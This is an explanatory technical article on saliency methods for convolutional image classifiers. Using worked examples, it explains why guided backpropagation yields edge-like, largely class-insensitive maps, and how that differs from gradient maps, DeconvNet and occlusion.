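# Why guided backpropagation draws contours, and how it differs from occlusion and ablation

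## The two kinds of map and what they are asked to show

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class it knows, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is meant to explain one of those scores by giving each pixel a number for its part in the output. Guided backpropagation makes such a map by sending a modified gradient from the score back through the network to the pixels. Occlusion changes only the image, covering one patch at a time and recording how the score changes. It is one of the perturbation-based explanations, which change something and measure the effect on the output.

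In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation and occlusion to a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, using VGG, a standard classifier of the period. Guided backpropagation produced something close to a line drawing, with thin contours and fine detail. Occlusion produced a broad, soft patch over one animal. When they asked about "boxer" instead of "tiger cat", the patch moved from the cat to the dog, but the line drawing stayed nearly identical. Both pictures are meant to explain the same score from the same network. Which of them shows what the network used depends on how each picture is produced and on the meaning of "used", which is unclear.

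### The parts of the network

The classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, which has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each entry in a feature map is the output of one unit. A ReLU then leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Max-pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

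*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters, each 7 pixels square. After the ReLU and pooling, this gives 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps below them, and the fifth produces 256 maps of 6 by 6. Fully connected layers follow, and each unit in the first takes a weighted sum of all 9,216 values. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

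Most explanation methods start from a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images to maximise a class's score.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of derivatives, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Each derivative measures how fast the logit would rise if that value increased by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, working layer by layer from the logit back towards the image. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, while an explanation keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels.

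### Three rules for the way back

Simonyan and colleagues compared their gradient method with the earlier DeconvNet of Zeiler and Fergus and found that the two differ only at ReLU layers. Both methods apply the flipped filter when going back through a convolution, and both send the signal back through max-pooling to the position that held the maximum.

Write y for the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, R for the gradient that arrives from the layer above, and T for what the ReLU passes on to the layer below. The bracket [condition] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. In substance, the definitions that Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, set out are these:

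- Gradient map: T = R × [y > 0]
- DeconvNet: T = R × [R > 0]
- Guided backpropagation: T = R × [y > 0] × [R > 0]

The factor [y > 0] is the forward mask. It is part of the true derivative, because a ReLU with a negative input outputs zero, and a tiny change to that input doesn't change the output. The factor [R > 0] is the backward ReLU, a design choice that isn't part of the derivative.

Three units are enough to see the difference.

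| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input y | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient from above R | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed on for the gradient map | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Passed on by DeconvNet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 1 was active on this image, and raising it would lower the logit. The gradient map gives it −1, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. Unit 2 was off, so it contributed nothing to the output, but DeconvNet still passes a value of 4 back through it. Only unit 3, which was active and raises the logit, has a nonzero value under all three rules.

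Losing the −1 changes the values computed further down. Suppose a pixel feeds unit 1 with weight 5 and unit 3 with weight 1. Its true derivative is 5 × (−1) + 1 × 5 = 0, so a small change to that pixel does not change the logit. Guided backpropagation gives the same pixel 5 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5. It has removed the negative term that cancelled the positive one, so a pixel with no net local effect appears bright in the map. In a deep network this happens at every ReLU layer, so the finished map is generally not the derivative of the logit.

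### Where the methods came from

Both styles of picture come from a 2013 paper by Zeiler and Fergus. Deconvolutional networks had existed since 2011 as a technique for learning without labels, and Zeiler and Fergus used one to probe a classifier that was already trained. They kept one unit's activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse back to pixels. They applied a ReLU on the backward pass so that their reconstructions, like the feature maps, would never be negative. They also slid a grey square over the image and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. This was the original form of occlusion, though later users often record the logit instead.

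Simonyan and colleagues proposed the gradient map for convolutional classifiers later that year, crediting Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar idea for other classifiers. They ranked pixels by the size of the derivative and took the largest across the three colour channels. Such pixels, in their reading, are those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". The maps were noisy to look at, but they carried information about location. With a colour-segmentation step on top, they yielded object boxes with a 46.4% error on the 2013 ImageNet localisation task, although the network had never seen a box in training. (ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs; the winner, which did train on boxes, had 29.9%.)

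Guided backpropagation was a by-product of *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), which mainly aimed to show that a network could do without max-pooling. DeconvNet relies on the recorded positions of the pooling maxima to put its reconstruction in the right place, and without them it gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined DeconvNet's rule with that of ordinary backpropagation. They justified the backward ReLU on the grounds that negative gradients belong to neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study, and they wanted to see what raises it.

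"Striving for Simplicity" used guided backpropagation mainly to show what activates individual units. For filters in the sixth and ninth layers, the paper took the ten image patches that activated each filter most strongly and drew what in each patch had activated it. It also included pictures for units in the last layers, including the one just before the softmax. The paper claimed that the method "produces sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions" than its predecessors and doesn't need pooling positions. It supported these claims with side-by-side images and acknowledged that the result is an "imputed" gradient, not a true one. It did not test whether removing the highlighted pixels would change a classification.

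Some later users have treated guided backpropagation maps as explanations of a decision, which is a much stronger claim than saying the maps show what excites a unit. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), for example, applies the same ReLU rule to heart recordings and presents the result as the relevance of each input feature to an output score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) more cautiously describes a modified backward signal that produces "sharper edge-like maps".

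### Three things "evidence" can mean

Talk of "the model's evidence" runs together at least three questions.

The gradient map shows *sensitivity*, meaning the pixels at which a small change would move the logit. It is exact for changes small enough that no ReLU switches on or off.

A *dependence* map shows which regions the output needs, and measuring this requires removing something. Occlusion covers a region with a fill value such as grey, while ablation removes an input region or an internal feature map, usually by setting it to zero. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) object that covering parts of the image cannot reveal which layer or filter is responsible for a bad dependence, and so is little help in repairing the network. This is a fair objection to occlusion as a repair tool, but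 it does not make the backward methods any better at measuring dependence.

*Activation*: which patterns in the image switched on the units involved? This is what DeconvNet and guided backpropagation were built for.

Even in a very small network, the output can depend on an input without being sensitive to small changes in it. For example, a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2. The derivative there is 0, so small changes in x have no effect. But setting x to 0 reduces the output to 0, so the output depended entirely on x.

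Zeiler and Fergus found that the part of an image that activates a feature map can differ from the part the classification depends on. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability fell most when the grey square covered the wheel. In another picture, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. They attributed the difference to the classifier using many feature maps, while the visualisation shows only one. They also found that activity in the feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the visualisation. DeconvNet had therefore located what activated the feature map, but its picture of the car did not show what the classification most depended on.

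In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) asked whether these methods succeed even at showing what was detected. They distinguish the function a network computes from the signal it detects, using a model with two inputs. The first input is a quantity of interest plus a nuisance, and the second is the nuisance alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. If the quantity is 0.5 and the nuisance is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5. The two inputs matter equally by sensitivity but differ in direction by dependence, since setting the first to zero lowers the output by 2.5 and setting the second to zero raises it by 2. The signal is only in the first input. Because the model has no ReLU, the gradient map, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all return the weights, 1 and −1, rather than the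 signal.

How much a two-input model shows about a deep network is debatable. Kindermans and colleagues tested the neurons of VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGG, and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weights did, which suggests that the problem also occurs in large networks. Nie and colleagues reply that a linear model cannot be a full explanation, since guided backpropagation and the gradient map are identical in a linear model but look nothing alike in real networks. The two positions are compatible, because the linear case shows that guided backpropagation is not guaranteed in general to recover the detected pattern but does not explain why it produces line drawings.

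### Faithfulness and class sensitivity

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network used to produce its output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines it strictly for images, requiring a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A heatmap that looks right because it covers a tumour fails this test if changing that region barely alters the prediction, while one that highlights something irrelevant to the disease can pass if the network relies on it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) more loosely requires highlighted features to reflect what the model actually uses, but this wording doesn't specify what counts as use.

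Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the concept of faithfulness is itself vague, and that better measurement alone will not fix this. One test they examine keeps only the highlighted part of the input and checks that the prediction stays the same. Another deletes the highlighted part and checks that the prediction gets worse. Suppose a network can recognise a car from either of two wheels, and a map highlights only one of them. The map does well on the first test because that wheel is enough for the prediction, but badly on the second because the network can still use the other wheel. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that each test checks a particular claim that someone has attributed to the explanation.

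In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is to be expected, since the methods measure different things. But someone who offers a guided backpropagation map as the reason for a classification is claiming that the classification depends on what the map highlights, and can still check that claim by changing the image.

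Class sensitivity is how much a map changes when one explains a different class for the same image. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map to be "class-discriminative", meaning that it locates the class in question and leaves out the rest. Low class sensitivity is not always a fault, since a network may well use the same pixels for two similar breeds of cat. But in the photograph of the cat and the dog, occlusion indicates that the two logits depend on different regions. If that is right, a map that stays the same for both classes cannot accurately show what each logit depends on.

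Poolpol and colleagues tested how losing class information affects Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM produces a coarse, class-specific map by weighting late feature maps by their gradients. Removing image patches in the order given by the map produced a score of 0.336, where lower is better and a random order scored 0.512. When they averaged the maps over the three possible diagnoses, the score worsened to 0.475, not far from random. The averaged version also used absolute gradients in place of a ReLU, so the averaging may not account for the whole loss. Averaging made almost no difference for GMAR, another method in the same comparison.

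## Why guided backpropagation draws edges: the mathematics

A guided backpropagation map shows recognisable structure where a gradient map of the same photograph shows speckle, and that structure consists mostly of outlines. The structure appears because the backward ReLU and the forward mask together return something close to a copy of the image. The filters that the network learned in training reduce this copy to outlines. The outlines are easier to explain, since even a network with a single filter produces them.

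### One filter and a step in brightness

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Write w(k, l) for the filter's nine weights, with k and l each running from −1 to 1. Write a(i, j) for the forward mask (1 or 0) at row i and column j. For a pixel away from the border, the derivative of the output is

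∂(output)/∂x(i, j) = sum over k and l of a(i − k, j − l) × w(k, l)

Each pixel lies in the windows of nine units and reaches each of them through a different weight. Its derivative is the sum of the weights that lead to active units. (Adebayo and colleagues write i + k and j + l, which suits a filter that the network flips before use.)

The effect can be seen in one dimension, with a signal that steps from dark to bright and the filter (−1, 0, +1). The filter subtracts each position's left neighbour from its right neighbour, and a unit is active only if its input is above zero.

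| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Forward mask | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Position 4, for example, is an input to two units. Unit 3 adds it and unit 5 subtracts it. Only unit 5 is active, so the derivative is −1. In the flat stretches, no unit is active, so the derivative is zero. The result is a dark line beside a bright line at the step and nothing elsewhere.

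The backward ReLU has no effect here. The output is a plain sum, so every unit receives a gradient of +1 and there are no negative values to remove. Guided backpropagation therefore produces the same result as the gradient map. DeconvNet has no forward mask, so it sends +1 back through every unit. Each position away from the ends of the signal then receives one +1 and one −1, which cancel, and the step disappears. The filter and the forward mask can therefore draw an edge without the backward ReLU.

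Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges by the pattern of active units. The pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so every pixel there gets the same value, but it changes at an edge. However, the value in a uniform region need not be zero. With the averaging filter (1, 1, 1), the map of this signal would be 0 on the dark side, rise through 1 and 2 at the step, and stay at 3 on the bright side until the signal ends, giving a filled shape instead of an outline. Outlines require filters whose positive and negative weights cancel. A closed contour needs several such filters, with different orientations and both directions of contrast. For example, if the signal stepped down instead of up, (−1, 0, +1) would give a negative output at the step, the ReLU would switch those units off, and the map would be blank.

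The calculation fails to distinguish weak edges from strong ones. The forward mask records whether a unit was active but not how strongly, so a step of 0.001 produces exactly the same map as a step of 1. In this network, the faint noise in a photograph of a plain wall would switch units on and off at random and fill the map with speckle as strong as any edge. The map also depends on how the mask treats an input of exactly 0. The formula in the paper counts a unit with that input as active, which turns on every unit in the example and makes the map zero everywhere.

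Adebayo and colleagues offer the one-filter case as an illustration and suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" when convolutional layers are stacked. The one-filter case can't be the whole explanation, because it produces the same edges for the gradient map and for guided backpropagation, while in a deep network the two look very different.

### Why a random network returns the picture

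The difference arises once gradients of both signs reach a ReLU. Nie and colleagues studied this in a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so anything recognisable in its map comes from the photograph and the procedure.

Their network has N filters. At each position j, a filter sees a patch of the image, y_j, which is a list of p numbers (27 for a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image). Write w_i for the weights of filter i and w_i · y_j for its output at that patch. After the ReLU, a fully connected layer with weights V_ij combines everything into a logit:

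logit = sum over i and j of V_ij × ReLU(w_i · y_j)

Every weight in both layers is an independent draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The gradient that arrives at each ReLU is simply its top weight V_ij, so guided backpropagation sends this list of p numbers back to patch j:

sum over i of ReLU(V_ij) × [w_i · y_j > 0] × w_i

It then puts each patch's list back in place and adds the lists where patches overlap. By the paper's Theorem 1, the result approaches the input image, up to an overall scale, as the number of filters grows.

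The proof starts with the top weights. They average zero, but the backward ReLU removes the negative ones and leaves an average of c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. Next come the filters. Think of each filter as an arrow in p dimensions and split it into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The forward mask keeps the filters whose part along the patch is positive. It has no bearing on the parts at right angles, which point every way equally often and cancel. What is left on average is an arrow in the direction of the patch:

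average of [w · y > 0] × w = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

Here ‖y‖ is the patch's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The top weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages multiply, and each filter contributes (c²/2π) × y_j/‖y_j‖ on average. If all patches have the same norm and every pixel lies in the same number of patches, the overlapping pieces add up to a multiple of the image.

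An example with two-pixel patches shows the cancelling. The patch is (3, 1), and eight filters of length 1 point in directions 45° apart, starting at 0°. The patch points at about 18°, so the filters at 315°, 0°, 45° and 90° are active. The top weights are −1 for the filters at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and +1 for the rest.

| | Filters that contribute | Sum sent back to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 45° and 315°, minus 0° and 90° | (0.4, −1.0) |
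| DeconvNet | 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | 45° and 315° | (1.4, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns an arrow within 18 degrees of the patch, even with so few filters. The gradient map's arrow is almost at right angles to the patch, and DeconvNet returns nothing.

Nie and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that with many filters both the gradient map and DeconvNet approach random noise. In the gradient map, the active filters tend to point towards the patch, but the top weights that multiply them have both signs, so their contributions cancel on average. In DeconvNet, the backward ReLU leaves only positive top weights, but without the forward mask the filters point in every direction and average to zero. Recovering the image requires both the forward mask and the backward ReLU. Guided backpropagation uses both, so the systematic part of its sum grows in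 proportion to the number of filters N, while the random part grows only with the square root of N, and more filters give a cleaner picture. In the gradient map and DeconvNet the systematic part is zero, so adding filters does not help.

The assumption of equal patch norms is false for photographs. Without it, the proof holds up to the last step, where each patch is divided by its own norm. The patches (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become the same multiple of (0.6, 0.8), so faint areas return as strongly as vivid ones. Each pixel keeps its sign but is multiplied by a larger factor where the values around it are small. Neighbouring pixels share most of their patches, so this factor changes gradually across the image. The map is therefore an easily recognisable version of the photograph with its local strength evened out.

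A weaker form of the result doesn't depend on randomness, so it also holds for trained weights. Guided backpropagation adds up filters that each satisfy w_i · y_j > 0, using only positive factors, so the dot product of the sum with the patch y_j can't be negative. In a network without bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its input), if you multiply the whole map by the image pixel by pixel and add up the products, the total can't be negative either, whatever the weights and whichever class the map is meant to explain. This doesn't establish how close the resemblance is.

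"Noise" in Theorem 2 refers to the values in the gradient map, but their locations can still carry some information. *ConwayNet* (2026) compares the average size of the gradient on and off the object in images of digits. In untrained networks, the gradient was typically about 12 times as strong per pixel on the object as off it, or about 8 times in versions with built-in lateral inhibition, where units suppress their neighbours. Training lowered the ratio to about 3 in the networks without inhibition. This is consistent with the theorem if the background is blank, because a patch of zeros activates no filter and sends nothing back. So even a plain gradient map can be concentrated on the object before the network has learned anything, though it doesn't draw the object.

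### Why the filters have to be small

Theorem 1 requires the number of filters to be "sufficiently large". Nie and colleagues use a known result on estimating the mean of a random list of numbers to conclude that an error of ε requires roughly p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in each filter and some factors are left out. For a 3 by 3 colour filter, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 requires about 2,700 filters. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes the entire image as input, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels p is 150,528 and the same formula gives about 15 million hidden units.

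They tested the prediction on a photograph of a tabby cat. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 by 3 gave a recognisable picture of the cat under guided backpropagation and noise under the other two rules. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise under all three. Guided backpropagation improved when they added filters to the convolutional network or hidden units to the fully connected one. But a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, tested on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels to save computation, still did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

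The formula alone doesn't predict the last result. The small image has 12,288 input values, so 70,000 hidden units is almost 6 per value. The convolutional network had 64 filters with 147 weights each, less than one filter for every two weights. If only this ratio mattered, the fully connected network should have produced the clearer picture. Overlapping windows probably explain part of the difference. The 7 by 7 windows moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel lay in about 12 of them, each with its own random top weights, and the errors partly cancelled. A fully connected network has only one window. The convolutional picture was also larger, 224 pixels on a side, and a viewer can recognise a cat through more grain in a large picture than in a small one. Nie and colleagues judged these pictures by eye. The experiment supports the claim that local connections matter, but it does not isolate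 filter size as the reason.

Overlap would also explain why 256 filters were enough for the cat when the formula gives 14,700. That figure is an upper bound for a single patch, and a picture can be recognisable with an error much larger than 0.1.

### Max-pooling and deeper networks

DeconvNet gives recognisable pictures in practice, although Theorem 2 predicts noise. The networks where it works have max-pooling. In a network with only convolutions, ReLUs and fully connected layers, DeconvNet's backward pass depends on the photograph only through the chosen unit's activation, so two photographs that gave the unit the same activation would produce the same map. This explains why DeconvNet failed when Springenberg and colleagues applied it to the higher layers of a network without pooling.

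Max-pooling makes the DeconvNet map depend on the photograph, because the backward pass sends the signal to the recorded positions of the maxima. If any unit in a pooling window was active, the maximum belongs to an active unit, so the signal usually goes to a unit that the forward mask would have let it through. Nie and colleagues show that DeconvNet's formula then becomes approximately the same as that of guided backpropagation. When they added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the guided backpropagation and gradient maps stayed as they were.

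The approximation has two errors that adding more filters cannot remove. A window with no active units still sends its signal to one unit, and a window with several active units sends its signal to only one of them. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the odd texture in DeconvNet maps.

Results from trained networks mostly agree. Springenberg and colleagues added 2 by 2 max-pooling to their network after training, so that DeconvNet would have pooling positions to use, and guided backpropagation still produced much better images of the highest layers. Adding the pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images.

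In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the effects of these rules more systematically. They ran a trained classifier backwards from the most active unit in its last pooling layer, on a picture of a trilobite, under eight combinations of rules. At the ReLU step they used the backward ReLU, the forward mask, both or neither. At the pooling step they used either the recorded position of the maximum or the centre of the window. Image edges appeared only with the backward ReLU. The forward mask made them much sharper, and the recorded pooling positions improved the picture only slightly. With both ReLU rules and no recorded pooling positions, the image was arguably crisper than DeconvNet's. This fits the theory that pooling positions are a rough substitute for the forward mask and add little when the mask is already used.

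Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks by approximation. In a deep network, the gradients arriving at the first convolutional layer are the product of everything above it, rather than single random weights. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, these gradients are still approximately independent Gaussian values with mean zero in a random deep network, in which case the earlier argument applies unchanged. The proof leaves out the influence of any one weight on whether the unit above it is active. That influence is tiny for a single weight, but Theorem 1 depends on its sum over many filters.

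Keeping it would probably still not make the map show what matters to the network's decision. The arriving gradients would then tend to be larger for the most active first-layer units. If they were exactly proportional to activation, the average signal sent back would be proportional to the average of ReLU(w · y) × w, which is (c²/2) × y. This is again a copy of the image patch, but this time not divided by its norm. In the experiments, as the theory predicts, the gradient map for a randomly initialised VGG-16 was noise, while guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

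### From the whole picture to its outlines

The mathematics so far yields a copy of the photograph, surfaces included, but guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 preserves only parts of it. Training causes this difference. The proofs don't cover trained networks, because trained weights are not independent random draws. For these networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument, supported by inspecting weights and maps.

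Random filters point in every direction, so about half of them respond to any patch. Trained filters occupy a small part of the space of possible patches, which leaves "dead zones" of patches that activate no filter. First-layer filters in image classifiers typically resemble Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. A patch of plain wall or sky barely activates them, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the first layer will probably filter such patches out.

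A flat patch that produces almost no response can still appear in the picture, because the forward mask lets a unit through whenever its input is above zero, however slightly. Removing the patch requires something more, such as a negative bias that pushes weak responses below zero, or later layers that don't respond to the patch. The theory's formulas contain no biases, so it leaves this step open.

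Even where a patch does get through, edge filters cannot return its average brightness. If every filter's weights sum to zero, as in (−1, 0, +1), any combination of the filters also sums to zero over the patch, however bright the patch was. In the step example, the returned values −1, −1, +1, +1 mark the change from dark to bright but not the bright plateau beyond it. The argument is exact for filters that sum to zero and approximate for trained filters that nearly do. A map built from such filters has contrast at the edges and uniform grey between them, so it looks like a line drawing.

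The later convolutional layers also help select what appears in the map. To see which layers contribute, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left random weights above it. The guided backpropagation map lost more of the background as they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the fifth convolutional block. Adding the trained weights of the fully connected layers made almost no further difference, which may help explain why the chosen class hardly affects the map.

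They then did the reverse, randomizing the weights of one layer and keeping the trained weights in all the others. With a random first layer, the map was blurry. With a random layer in the third block, it was sharp but kept much of the background, and with one in the fifth block, it was sharp and the background was gone. The early layers therefore produce the sharp lines. Removing the background takes several layers, and no single late layer seems essential for it.

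Crisp lines don't require edge filters in the first layer, however. In the network that Springenberg and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the usual Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer, yet guided backpropagation still gave sharp images. Edges can evidently be selected in later layers, so an explanation based only on the first layer is too narrow.

If the filters select edges, an ordinary edge detector should give a similar picture without any network. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation on trained VGG-16 with about the simplest detector possible, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. For the three photographs they show, the results look very similar at first glance but differ in the background. The detector marks every change in brightness from left to right, including those in grass or foliage behind the object, while guided backpropagation leaves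 some of them out. The guided backpropagation map therefore contains a little more information than the detector's output, because it reflects which edges the convolutional layers respond to.

Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison with Inception v3, a later classifier, and found that guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled an edge detector's output. They also set everything in an image except its edges to zero and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation, the new map looked much like the original. Although this comparison was made by eye, it tests the edge account more directly than a side-by-side picture does, because it shows that removing the surfaces had little effect on the map. It doesn't show whether removing them would also have little effect on the classification.

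The status of the theory for trained networks has changed little in later work by other researchers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general result about methods that send only positive quantities backwards. A long product of matrices without negative entries converges to one that returns the same pattern, up to scale, whatever enters it. Guided backpropagation looks like an obvious candidate for this theorem, but it falls outside. Its matrices contain negative weights, and it removes negative values only after each multiplication. That removal makes the backward pass non-linear, so no fixed product of matrices can describe it. Sixt and colleagues treat it as a different kind of failure and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, with which they say their results agree. (Sixt had earlier found an error in the proof of Theorem 1, which the published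 version acknowledges.)

The network's architecture also affects the maps in ways the theory doesn't predict. Nie and colleagues found that ResNet-50, with both random and trained weights, behaved much like VGG-16, except that its maps also had a grid-like texture. ResNet-50 contains skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. They conjecture that these connections cause the grid, but did not test this by removing them. Such a grid in a guided backpropagation map need not correspond to anything in the photograph.

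## Why the map hardly changes with the class

The logits for "tiger cat" and "boxer" differ only in the network's last layer. In VGG-16, this layer gives each class its own list of 4,096 weights, one for each unit in the layer below. The two classes share all earlier weights, and they share the forward masks because the masks depend only on the photograph. Switching from the cat to the dog therefore changes only the numbers that start the backward pass, and the map can show the difference only if it persists through all the layers below.

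### What the first fully connected layer sends back

VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers. Nie and colleagues concentrate on the first, fc1, which takes in the output of the last convolutional block. Guided backpropagation could start from any single fc1 unit and would then produce a picture for that unit. The map for a class is roughly a weighted sum of these pictures:

map for class k ≈ sum over m of (signal from class k at unit m) × (picture from unit m)

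The signal is the modified gradient that reaches unit m from the class's logit. The backward ReLU sets negative signals to zero, so the choice of class can change how much of each unit's picture is added to the map but can never cause a picture to be subtracted.

According to Nie and colleagues, the pictures from different fc1 units are nearly the same. They plotted histograms of the weights leading into two randomly chosen units, and both were close to the same narrow bell curve. If the pictures are nearly the same, any sum of them with non-negative weights is the same picture, only brighter or fainter, and normalising the map for display removes that difference.

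Suppose one unit's picture has the values 10 and 4 at two pixels, and another's has 9 and 5. If one class weights the units 3 to 1, the weighted averages are 9.75 and 4.25. If another weights them 1 to 3, they are 9.25 and 4.75. With negative weights, one class could use 1 and −1 and the other −1 and 1, and the results would be opposites, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The backward ReLU rules out negative weights, so the part the pictures have in common can't cancel.

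Two units with the same histogram of weights don't necessarily send back the same picture. Units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), for example, have identical histograms but respond to opposite patterns. The theory of random networks suggests why the arrangement of the weights might not matter, since guided backpropagation in those networks returns the photograph whichever random weights a unit has. The experiment with partly trained networks supports this more directly, since the map looked almost the same when only the fully connected layers had random weights. In such a network, the logit for "tabby" is a random combination of features and has nothing to do with cats, so the map can't depend much on the class.

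ResNet-50 has no fc1 layer, yet its maps behave in much the same way, so the argument about fc1 isn't the whole explanation. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions before it computes the logits. Sixt and colleagues point out that, going backward, this averaging layer gives every position the same list of numbers. Choosing "dog" therefore can't favour the dog's side of the photograph at the start of the backward pass, and any preference for a location has to come from the layers below.

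### Measuring the change

Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights on 10,000 ImageNet test images. For each image, they chose two logits at random, computed a map for each and took the Euclidean distance between the two maps. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. In the trained network, it was slightly smaller for guided backpropagation than for DeconvNet.

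A large distance doesn't show that a map locates the class. The gradient map also changed a lot in the random network, which has learned no classes. Two unrelated patterns of noise, each scaled to length 1, are about 1.4 apart, so noise alone can produce a large distance. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) describes another way the measure can mislead. For deep Taylor decomposition, a related backward method, the maps for two classes were sometimes almost identical and sometimes far apart. They were far apart because a class with a negative logit had a map of zeros. Small distances are easier to interpret, and they are evidence against guided backpropagation.

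The comparison also depends on which classes are chosen. Two classes picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 are usually both absent from the photograph, and it is unclear what a map for an absent class should show. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) compares the classes with the highest and lowest scores, on the grounds that the network usually relies on different features for them. A photograph that contains both classes, such as the one of the cat and the boxer, is a stricter test because the two maps should highlight different places.

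Nie and colleagues also changed the network's decision while leaving the photograph almost intact. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and VGG-16 then classified a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as copies of the image should. If they had explained the decision, they should have changed with it. The demonstration uses only one photograph. It also changes both the explained logit and some of the forward masks, so it doesn't show which of the two changed the gradient map.

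Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested guided backpropagation and two related methods in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. They likewise found that sending back only positive gradients makes the maps insensitive to the predicted output.

### How a backward signal loses its class

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) methods pass a class's score backwards and give each unit a share according to its contribution. Some versions count only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues' theorem about long products of such matrices applies to these versions.

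A small example shows why the product tends to a single direction. The matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the signal starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Layers passed | "Cat" signal | "Dog" signal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
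| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
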